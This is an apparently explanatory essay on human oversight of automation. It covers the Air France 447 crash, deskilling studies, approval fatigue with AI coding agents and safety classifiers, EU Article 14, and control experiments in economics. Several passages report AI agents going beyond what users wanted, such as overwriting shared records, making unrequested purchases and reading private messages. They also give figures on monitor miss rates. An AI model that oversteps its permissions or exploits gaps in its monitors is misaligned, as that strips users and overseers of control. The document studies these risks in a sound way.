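On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012. The accident is the best-known case of pilots failing to take over from an automatic system, and it involved almost the same fault as the one in Casner and colleagues' hardest test.

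The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the tubes used to measure the aircraft's airspeed. As the Flight Safety Foundation explains, the flight control system then responded as designed by rejecting the unreliable readings, switching off the autopilot and automatic thrust, and changing to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The copilots, who had not chosen when to take over, had to fly by hand at high altitude without a reliable airspeed reading.

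The pilot who was flying moved the controls from side to side almost as far as they would go. He also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed rapidly. The BEA's report, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, attributes these excessive movements to startle and emotional shock when the autopilot disconnected. An aircraft that climbs too steeply loses speed and stalls, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

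A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. When the captain returned, about 90 seconds after the trouble began, the aircraft had already stalled. The crew never diagnosed the stall. The timeline in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) puts the impact four minutes and 23 seconds after the emergency began.

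Both of the losses that Bainbridge described appear in this account. The copilots lost track of the situation. The BEA wrote that within the first minute, their failed attempts to understand it and the breakdown of their cooperation led to a "total loss of cognitive control". They also lacked skill for this task. *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2012) notes that they had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. *French probe of 2009 crash in Atlantic blames pilots, poor training* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) reports that a review of their training found no convincing evidence that they had properly developed and maintained the necessary skills. Because nobody had taught them to fly by hand at high altitude, they could not have lost that skill through automation.

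Much else contributed. The probes iced up, and it was dark. The pilots had no display of the angle at which the wings met the air, which would have shown the stall directly. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer treated the readings as invalid, so a pilot who correctly lowered the nose could set it off again. According to the German broadcaster DW, chief investigator Alain Bouillard told reporters that only a very experienced crew with a clear understanding of the situation could have stabilised the aircraft.

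The case is an example of the out-of-the-loop problem, but it cannot prove that years of flying with automation caused the crash. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment also had long experience with automation, and nearly all lowered the nose when they faced a similar fault. However, they were in a simulator and knew it was a test.

The accident does strongly support Bainbridge's point about designers. FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft's safety certification assumed that pilots would behave in certain ways and have certain abilities. The BEA found that this crew did not, which invalidated the assumptions. The aircraft's safety had depended on a human backup much weaker than its designers supposed.

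### Doctors and programmers

A 2025 Polish study raised the same concern about doctors. Budzyń and colleagues looked at four centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. Doctors then used the system on some days and worked without it on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after.

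That is a fall of six percentage points within a few months among experienced doctors. If the AI caused it, the doctors may have been searching less actively, since a perceptual skill learned over thousands of examinations seems unlikely to vanish so quickly. But the researchers did not randomly choose which doctors or centres were exposed to AI, so a change in patients, workload or something else may explain part of the fall. The study also cannot show whether the doctors would have recovered if the AI had been permanently removed.

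A randomised trial with programmers avoids the problem of establishing cause, but it addresses a different question. In January 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published an experiment with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had to complete two tasks using Trio, a set of programming tools that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the finished code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

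The engineers who had used AI scored an average of 50 per cent, and those who had worked by hand scored 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, which is what someone supervising an AI programmer needs to do. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could have been chance. The engineers without AI had run into more errors, and the researchers think fixing them helped these engineers learn.

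How people used the AI seems to have mattered. Four engineers who let it write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, close to the average of the group without AI. These groups are small, and the engineers chose their own way of working, so more curious people may have asked better questions. The quiz also came minutes after the task, and nobody knows whether the gap would last.

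The trial is closer to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators, who supervise a process they never learned to run. An engineer who skips the struggle of learning Trio has less skill to supervise with. The trial did not test whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have.

### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic (2025) describes a "paradox of supervision": using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the coding skills that may fade with too much use of Claude. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in an average of 59 per cent of their daily work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 per cent of it, so most of the work still needed supervision.

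One engineer worried less about being unable to write code alone than about being unable to use AI safely. Another said that tracking down a difficult error by hand means reading a lot of material that turns out to be irrelevant to the error but helps build a picture of how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so she no longer does that reading. A senior engineer said that he mostly used AI where he already knew what the answer should look like, and that he had gained that knowledge by programming "the hard way".

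Anthropic also found that supervisors stepped in less. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human messages per session with its coding tool fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The longest run of actions that the AI took without human input rose from about 10 to about 21.

These figures show more delegation but don't measure whether anyone became worse at supervising. The engineers reported their own worries, knowing that their employer could identify their answers. Some also thought that they were learning faster with AI. The survey is good evidence that people who supervise AI recognise Bainbridge's problem in their own work, but only studies that test people's skills can show whether those skills decline.

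### Does it matter if the skill is gone?

Several of the engineers were not worried. One admitted that his skills were fading but thought they could come back if he needed them, and added, "I just don't need them anymore!" Another said that people who fear getting rusty assume programming will one day go back to how it was before AI, which he did not expect.

Losing a skill to automation does not always mean losing control. Early programmers, for example, managed a computer's memory by hand. Newer programming languages do this automatically, and most engineers no longer understand it in depth. Few people would call that a loss of control, because the automatic method is reliable and ordinary programmers seldom have to take over from it. People don't need to practise taking over from a system if they will never have to do it, or if something else can do it better.

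Bainbridge's advice on what to do when an automatic system fails can test the engineers' reply. The advice depends on how quickly someone must act and whether the process can safely stop. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the system should shut itself down. If the process can wait for several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is wrong. If it can fail within seconds, as a nuclear reactor can, only a reliable automatic response will do. Where that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, nobody should build the plant. The operator's lost skill at taking over therefore matters mainly when the process can wait, because the automatic responses don't depend on it.

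An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so when its autopilot disengages, the pilots must take over immediately. If their flying skills have weakened, being able to relearn them in a few weeks does not help. Airlines therefore have a reason to make pilots practise without automation.

In software, how much an engineer's lost skills matter can depend on whether the old program is still available. Suppose an AI agent rewrites a company's payroll program, and the new version crashes on the morning salaries are due. If the company kept the old version, it can switch back within an hour, pay everyone on time, and give an engineer two weeks to relearn what she has forgotten. If it deleted the old version, she has to fix the new one that day with whatever skills she still has.

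Relearning a skill also requires having learned it before. Casner and colleagues found that pilots' well-practised hand-eye skills were largely intact after years of little use, but warned that this might not hold for pilots whose original training was weaker. A senior engineer who says her skills would come back may be right, but the same wouldn't apply to a junior engineer who never learned those skills because she has always let AI write the code.

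Even a good fallback helps only if somebody notices that it is needed. Everyone notices if the new payroll program crashes, but if it underpays overtime by 2 per cent, the old version may sit unused for months because nobody reading the new code can see the mistake. For this reason Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. When they fail quietly, a supervisor may need the old skill just to know that something is wrong.

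## Does approving every step keep a person in control?

A supervisor who worries about missing a quiet failure can make the delegate ask before every step. Many AI agents work this way, asking the user to allow or refuse each command or file change. Nothing happens without her approval, so she seems unable to lose control.

How much control she really has depends partly on how many requests she has to review. If she has six hours a day for reviewing, she can spend six minutes on each of 60 requests, but only 36 seconds on each of 600. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can properly check 120 of the 600. A dangerous request has a one-in-five chance of being among them, unless she can tell at a glance which requests need a proper check.

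Perhaps only 30 of the 600 requests could do lasting damage. If the agent asked only about those, she would have 12 minutes for each. Reviewing the other 570 takes time away from those 30, which is the same control paradox as the manager's pile of letters. But someone or something has to pick out the 30, and she will never see a dangerous request that gets left out.

### How an approver stops reading

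Besides lacking time, people tend to go along with what an automated system suggests and disregard evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. In one study, pilots received a false automated alert to shut off an engine. All of them shut it off, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. A permission prompt may have the same effect, because the agent has already proposed the action and the user only has to agree.

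Rare errors are also harder to detect than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage X-rays. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Dangerous requests from an AI agent may be rarer still. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, someone who approves everything unread makes the right decision 999 times out of 1,000, and has no bad outcome to learn from until the dangerous request arrives.

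### Alert fatigue in medicine

Doctors and nurses were dismissing computer warnings long before AI agents existed, a problem known as alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for it using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. One is overload, where a clinician who gets many alerts has trouble telling the useful ones from the rest. The other is desensitisation, where a clinician who has seen the same alert for months stops reacting to it.

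The records supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received during a patient's visit. They were also 10 per cent less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones for the same patient. Having more patients made no difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

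Removing repeated alerts may therefore help more than reducing clinicians' workload. But the study was observational, and accepting an alert is not the same as paying attention to it. A doctor who carefully reads a warning about a drug her patient has taken safely for years may be right to dismiss it.

Research in hospitals suggests the same. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable patient monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30. Staff sometimes switched the alarms off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* summarises a study of UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. That study relied partly on the nurses' own reports.

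Clinicians' own reports of alert fatigue can also be misleading. Some of those interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

### Do programmers read the prompts?

Approval fatigue is paying less attention to permission requests as they accumulate. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the permission questions, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time and 20.6 per cent said they approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

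In the same survey, more than three-quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. Many also oversaw the agent in other ways, with 69.2 per cent interrupting or redirecting it while it worked and 52.3 per cent checking the result afterwards. If people do what they say, a user could skim hundreds of harmless requests and still stop a dangerous one.

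Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested whether people would approve a dangerous command. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and until that August it asked users for approval before running commands by default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

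Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automatic classifier, a program that examines each action an agent proposes and blocks those it judges dangerous. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier stopped 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
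| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, so the commands it missed were probably also harder for people to recognise.

Testers also did worse after more prompts. About 17 per cent refused the dangerous command when it came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

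This fall fits both approval fatigue and the control paradox, since the earlier, harmless prompts seem to have made people less likely to stop the dangerous one. But fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failure, because about 83 per cent of testers approved the command even early on. Some may already have had a habit of clicking "allow" from their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command, and a user whose own programming skills had faded would have the same difficulty.

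The large gap between the testers and the classifier shows only that the classifier was the better check. It is not evidence of a control paradox, because even a prompt that stops 5 per cent of dangerous commands stops more than no check at all.

### Switching the prompts off

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. These rejections show that users don't agree to everything by reflex, but the two rates don't measure the same thing, since users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach and not because they have spotted a danger.

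A plan also gives them more to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative format. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a script called setup.py. The prompt looks routine, but a user who approves it approves whatever code the script contains.

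Many users stop the prompts from appearing. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks. It also found that 62 per cent of users had either used this mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

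Requiring approval for every step may be the clearest case of a control paradox in the use of AI agents. A user who would have read ten prompts a day gets 300 and turns them all off, so a less demanding rule would have left her with more control. Nobody knows how many of the users who turn off the prompts would have kept them on if there had been fewer. Some would probably have turned off anything that slowed them down.

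Reading every prompt would not fully solve the problem either, because steps that look harmless can add up to a harmful result. An agent whose user has told it not to share customers' addresses might ask to copy a customer list into a project folder, and an hour later ask to publish the folder. Each request looks reasonable by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a prompt that shows what the next action would lead to, given the earlier ones. Reviewers who saw such prompts approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster than reviewers who had the same evidence in an ordinary log, but the sample was too small to be confident about the difference in approvals.

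### How far can the experiment be trusted?

Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people. Anthropic does not say whether the experimenters timed that prompt at random. If it always came halfway through a session, for example, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts would be those who got the most prompts, perhaps because they clicked through them without reading. The fall would then partly reflect differences between the testers rather than fatigue.

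The testers were also not working on their own code. People with nothing to lose may approve a command that they would refuse on a computer holding a year of their work. But people may also be more careful than usual when they know someone is evaluating them.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and built the classifier. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which may be the kind a classifier catches best. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a harder test, in which the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but noted that it still let through 11 per cent of the planted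 commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the classifier resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

Anthropic's data from real work have a different weakness, because users chose which mode to work in. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which could explain the higher rate.

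People did far better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). One group of 34 people with no professional background in software supervised a simulated assistant for a day of errands and had to approve or block each of its 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The participants blocked 59.6 per cent of these.

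Yan described every action in plain language and showed participants few prompts. More than a third of the prompts involved overreach, so errors weren't rare. Anthropic's experiment differed in all these respects and others, and nobody knows which of these explains the different results. But Yan's result shows that people who approve every step don't always miss nearly all the overreach.

It also complicates the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. Another 35 participants first set their own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task.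 Perhaps setting the rules had reassured them. Their ratings of their own control did not differ reliably from the other participants' ratings. However, Yan assigned some of this group without randomisation, so they may have differed from the other participants from the start.

### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

A weak check can also do harm by persuading other people that a system is safe. Ben Green reviewed government policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He doubted that people can provide the oversight these policies require, and concluded that the policies legitimise flawed systems.

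A city might want to use a program that flags benefit claims for fraud investigation. Critics object that it often flags honest people. The city promises that a caseworker will make every final decision, which weakens the objection, and the program goes into use. If the caseworkers then mostly follow its recommendations, honest people are worse off than if the city had made no promise and abandoned the program. Before the public decides whether to accept the program, Green would require the city to justify using it at all and to provide evidence that caseworkers can correct its mistakes.

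His argument depends on what governments would do without a rule requiring oversight. If the city would have abandoned the program, the rule has reduced the public's control and the case is a control paradox. If it would have run the program with no caseworker, even a weak check may spare a few people. A review of policies cannot show which would have happened, because it covers only what governments require.

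The caseworker may also take the blame for decisions she barely influenced. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares a human operator in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology. One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France flight 447.

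An engineer who approves 600 commands a day is in a similar position if one of them deletes a database. She is on record as having approved it, although she had 36 seconds to decide. If only she is blamed, the company that designed the approval prompts has less reason to improve them.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires more than a person who approves an AI system's actions. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when something goes wrong, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The law does not generally require approval of every step, and says that oversight should fit the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. The rules are stricter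 for systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. Two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough. The pilots who shut off their engine knew what they should do, and studies of training against the bias have had mixed results.

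These requirements do not apply yet. The first were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems for public authorities that are on the market before those rules take effect have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

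### When is a person's approval worth having?

One reason to keep human approval is that somebody should answer for what an agent does. A customer or a court can ask a person why she allowed a payment, and she can explain herself, make amends or lose her job. A classifier can't do any of these. But it is fair to hold her accountable only if she had the time and information to make the decision. Otherwise she becomes a crumple zone, absorbing the blame for mistakes she had no real chance to catch.

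A person is most likely to have time to check a request properly when requests are rare. An engineer who has to approve the deletion of a live database once a year can easily spare an afternoon to check the request, and her attention hasn't been dulled by a run of similar prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A person may also catch errors that a classifier shares with the agent. Anthropic's classifier is itself a Claude model, so it and the agent could fail to recognise the same kind of harm. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something, but this would not remove a weakness they share. However, the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so routine approval is a poor way to find out whether a person would notice harm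 that both models miss.

The strongest reason to ask the user is that she knows what she wanted. When Anthropic examined actions that its classifier had wrongly allowed, it found that in most cases the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared record of earlier work. The user could have settled this in seconds. But her answer is good evidence of what she wants only if she has read the prompt. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. That mistake would matter even more if developers used the approvals to train AI.

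Some of the 52 real actions in Anthropic's harder test were included because an employee had refused them during ordinary work. So people do stop agents, at least on their own projects. The test cannot show how often, because it leaves out every dangerous action that nobody noticed.

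## Do people work less well for someone who controls them?

An approval rule affects the delegate as well as the person who reads the requests. A clerk who has written good letters for ten years and must now get each one signed may conclude that his manager thinks he is careless or dishonest. He can't refuse the rule, but he can stop staying late to help difficult customers, which no rule required. The hidden cost of control is the effort a delegate withholds because the principal chose to control him.

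Control can make some people work less well without creating a control paradox. The rule that offends the conscientious clerk may also get some work out of a lazy one, and the manager benefits overall if she gains more from the lazy clerk than she loses from the conscientious one.

### A game with a minimum

The best-known experiment on this question is *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). It paired people anonymously, one as principal and one as delegate. The delegate started with 120 points, which were worth money, and the principal had none. The delegate chose how many points to give up, and the principal received double that number. Giving up points stands for effort, which benefits the principal more than it burdens the delegate. A delegate who cared only about money would give nothing, while one who wanted an equal split would give 40, leaving both with 80.

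Before the delegate chose how much to give, the principal could impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. Each delegate said in advance how much he would give with the minimum and how much without it. The experimenters could therefore compare the same person under both conditions, which isn't possible with the bank that sends inspectors only to its worst branches.

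Imposing a minimum of 5 cut the average amount given from 25.1 points to 12.2, so the principal's income fell by about half. A minimum of 10, which Falk and Kosfeld tested on 72 delegates, cut the average from 23 to 17.5. A minimum of 20 cut it by only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. The lowest minimum did the most damage because it guaranteed the principal too little to make up for the goodwill she lost.

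When the minimum was 10, 57 per cent of delegates gave less under control, 25 per cent gave more, and the rest gave the same. Most principals left their delegates free. When the minimum was 5, 26 per cent imposed it, and when it was 10, 29 per cent did.

The delegates might have given less simply because they took the minimum as a suitable amount. To check this, Falk and Kosfeld ran another version in which the rules, rather than the principal, required at least 10 points. These delegates gave more than those whose principal had imposed the same minimum, so the principal's decision seems to have mattered more than the number. When asked how they felt about being controlled, delegates who had reacted badly most often mentioned distrust and a lack of autonomy.

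### How many resentful delegates does it take?

Suppose the required minimum is 10 points and there are two kinds of delegate. A generous one would freely give 25 points but gives only 12 when controlled, so the principal's income from him drops from 50 to 24, a loss of 26. A selfish one would freely give nothing but must give 10 when controlled, so the principal gains 20. With equal numbers of each, control lowers the principal's income by an average of 3 points per delegate.

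Whether control raises the principal's income depends on how many of the delegates are generous. If a share p are generous, her income changes by an average of 20(1 − p) − 26p, or 20 − 46p, points per delegate. She gains 8.5 points per delegate if a quarter are generous, breaks even at about 43 per cent, and loses 14.5 if three-quarters are. Two principals can therefore impose the same rule and get opposite results, and neither can predict which without knowing her delegates fairly well.

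A principal may also care about more than the average. With equal numbers of both kinds and no minimum, half of the principals receive 50 points and half receive nothing. With the minimum, half receive 24 and half receive 20. Control therefore backfires for a principal who wants the highest average, but it is sensible insurance for one who needs 20 points to pay her rent, because she can now rely on getting them.

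### Repeating the experiment

In 2012 Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner published four repetitions of the experiment, with 476 participants. Some delegates again gave less when controlled, but this loss seldom outweighed the benefits of control. *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control* (Burdin, Halliday and Landini, 2018) reports that in the repetitions with a minimum of 10, between 41 and 45 per cent of delegates gave less when controlled, compared with 57 per cent in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment. More delegates than in that experiment gave almost nothing unless they had to.

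Ziegelmeyer and his colleagues also gave their participants the original study's questionnaire, which asks how motivated people would be in imaginary jobs. The answers were similar to those in the original study, but the behaviour in the game was not. The researchers then had another 228 people play for a flat fee, with points that were worth nothing. This time the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits. One likely reason is that generosity costs nothing when points are worthless, so people promise a trusting principal a lot and have more to take back from a controlling one. An employer who asks staff how they would react to a new control may therefore overestimate how much effort she would lose.

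Some of the other failed replications are weaker evidence than they look. Burdin and colleagues repeated the game with 38 delegates and a minimum of 10. The average amount given fell from 21.2 to 17.5, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall ran from −0.7 to 8.2, which includes both zero and the 5.5-point fall that Falk and Kosfeld found. Kessler and Leider (2013), in *Finding the Cost of Control*, make the same point about a 2007 replication by Hagemann. The fall there was 5.3 points, almost as large as the original, but with only 30 delegates in each version it was not statistically significant.

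Hagemann had a different objection, to the wording of the instructions. Delegates left free gave more when they had been told that the principal could "force" them than when they had been told "constrain". Hagemann took this as a sign that participants in the original experiment had been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

In Burdin and colleagues' replication, the average changed little because delegates responded to control in opposite ways. The 42 per cent who gave less under control cut their gifts from 36.2 points to 18.8 on average, while the 37 per cent who gave more raised theirs from 1.9 to 11.6. At those rates, a principal would need about nine delegates who give more under control for every five who give less to break even.

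The original study claimed that many people hold back when someone controls them, and almost every repetition has supported this. It also claimed that this leaves the principal worse off, but that has not held up as a general rule. Whether the principal loses depends on who the delegates are and how the control works.

### Limits that bind both sides

Kessler and Leider looked for the conditions under which control does leave the principal worse off. Their 464 participants played a similar game 20 times with changing partners, as principal in some rounds and delegate in others. Before each round, the two players could agree that whoever became the delegate would give 40 points. Nobody enforced the agreement, but it created an expectation of good behaviour. The minimum was only 4 points.

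When a pair had made no agreement, control did no harm and sometimes helped. Between 64 and 75 per cent of the delegates in these pairs gave 4 points or fewer even when they were not controlled, so there was little goodwill for control to reduce.

Among pairs with an agreement, the effect depended on who imposed the minimum and whom it bound:

| How the minimum came about | Average change in points given |
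|---|---|
| The principal imposed it on the delegate | −5.2 |
| One player imposed it on the other before they knew their roles | −9.1 |
| One player imposed it on both before they knew their roles | −2.3 (could be chance) |
| Both players had to ask for it | +2.4 |

The share of delegates who kept to the agreed 40 points fell from 56 to 41 per cent when the principal imposed the minimum on them. When the minimum applied to whichever player became the delegate, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. A limit is harder to take as an insult when the principal has accepted it too.

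Kessler and Leider measured the gain from mutual consent by comparing delegates whose partner had asked for the minimum with delegates whose partner had not. Some delegates in the second group had asked for the minimum themselves, and they seem to have punished partners who refused, perhaps suspecting them of planning to give nothing. In pairs where neither player asked, delegates gave an average of 27 points, more than the 22.2 given when the partner did ask. So consent appears to remove the resentment, but the experiment is poor evidence that an agreed limit works better than no limit when nobody wants one.

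Control also caused little net loss when the minimum was higher. In additional sessions with 94 people, the principal could demand at least 10 points instead of 4. Under control, 46 per cent of delegates kept to the agreed 40 points, compared with 57 per cent without it. The higher minimum made up for most of this difference, so the average fell only slightly, from 29.5 to 28.2. Among pairs without an agreement, the same minimum raised the average from 5.6 to 13.3.

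People also differed in how they reacted to being controlled. Those who seldom imposed the minimum as principals gave 4.5 points less when someone imposed it on them, while those who imposed it often hardly reacted. The pattern remained when Kessler and Leider classified people by their first decision as principal and looked only at later rounds, which counts against the explanation that players had learned from their own resentment that control is a bad idea. Kessler and Leider suggest that a chief executive can safely control middle managers who control their own staff.

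They conclude that control harms the principal only when four conditions all hold: delegates already feel they ought to work hard, the control is one-sided, it is too weak to force much effort, and the delegates would not use it themselves. This claim is much narrower than Falk and Kosfeld's, and it explains why some repetitions found a net loss and others didn't. But several of the differences behind it are of borderline statistical significance, and the effects were generally weaker when only the first ten rounds of each session were considered. The conditions are therefore better treated as a guide to when control is likely to do harm than as an exact boundary.

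The manager who has to sign every letter could easily meet all four. Her clerks are conscientious, the rule applies only to them, and although her signature can stop a bad letter, it can't make anyone write a kind one. If she instead required a colleague's signature on every letter promising money, including her own, the clerks would have less reason to take the rule personally.

### Do delegates punish distrust or reward trust?

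A delegate who gives 36 points to a principal who trusts him and 19 to one who doesn't could be punishing distrust, or he could equally be rewarding trust. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in Falk and Kosfeld's main experiment, but they have different consequences for a principal considering handing the controls to someone else.

Burdin and colleagues separated them by having a third person decide, with no input from the principal, whether the delegate had to give at least 10 points. This person received a flat $5 and so gained nothing from the delegate's effort, much like an outside regulator or a consultant who writes a company's rules.

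| Who decided | Average given without the minimum | Average given with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The principal (38 delegates) | 21.2 | 17.5 |
| A neutral third person (53 delegates) | 12.9 | 18.0 |

When the third person imposed the minimum, the hidden cost of control almost disappeared. Only two of the 53 delegates gave less with the minimum than without it, and control raised the principal's average income by about 10 points. An impersonal rule can therefore provide the benefit of control without causing resentment.

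The table also shows that delegates gave about the same under control whoever had imposed it, but when free they gave 21.2 points if the principal had chosen to trust them and 12.9 if a stranger had made that choice. Burdin and colleagues conclude that delegates mainly reward trust. If they are right, a manager does best to keep the power to control and let delegates see that she isn't using it. If she hands that power to a neutral body, she avoids resentment but also loses the gratitude, and may then need control she could otherwise have done without.

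In Falk and Kosfeld's version with a fixed minimum, by contrast, delegates gave more than those whose principal had imposed the same limit, who seem to have been punishing the principal. The results may differ because nobody could have left the delegate free under Falk and Kosfeld's fixed rule, whereas Burdin and colleagues' third person could have. The samples in the newer experiment are also small, and the difference between 21.2 and 12.9 only just reached statistical significance. Some people probably punish and others reward.

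Psychologists have offered another explanation, that people have a basic need for autonomy and lose motivation when anyone restricts them. If so, the third person's minimum should have caused resentment too. Burdin and colleagues also gave delegates a standard questionnaire about autonomy, and those who valued it more were no more likely to react badly to control. In this game, at least, people seem to have cared what the principal's choice showed about her opinion of them. People may want autonomy more in a forty-hour-a-week job than when making one decision about points.

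### Friends and strangers

Control seems likely to hurt most between people who are close. Parents who start paying a child to help in the house, or fining him for not helping, may destroy something that a firm and its supplier never had. *Incentives and Group Identity* (Masella, Meier and Zahn, 2012) tested this idea with 128 students in Mannheim. The experimenters divided the students into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, let each group discuss quiz questions in a private chat, and promised a prize to the group with the better score. Each delegate then played once with a principal from his own group and once with one from the other. He had 24 points, and the experimenters tripled whatever he gave the principal, who could demand a minimum of 1.

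Control reduced the average gift from 4.8 points to 3.7, so this experiment did reproduce a net loss for the principal. Masella and colleagues had set a very low minimum to make such a loss likely. Delegates gave much more to principals from their own group, but control reduced the average gift by about the same amount in both cases, from 6.1 to 4.9 within a group and from 3.4 to 2.5 between groups.

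The similar losses had different causes. Among delegates who would freely have given more than 1 point, only 21 per cent expected a principal from their own group to control them, while 57 per cent expected it from a principal in the other group. Those who had not expected control cut their gifts by 2.2 points on average, about twice as much as those who had. Control within a group therefore reduced gifts mostly because it disappointed delegates. But when Masella and colleagues compared delegates with the same expectations, those controlled by an outsider reacted more strongly. Delegates who had expected control cut their gifts by 1.3 points for an outsider and 0.4 points for a member of their own group.

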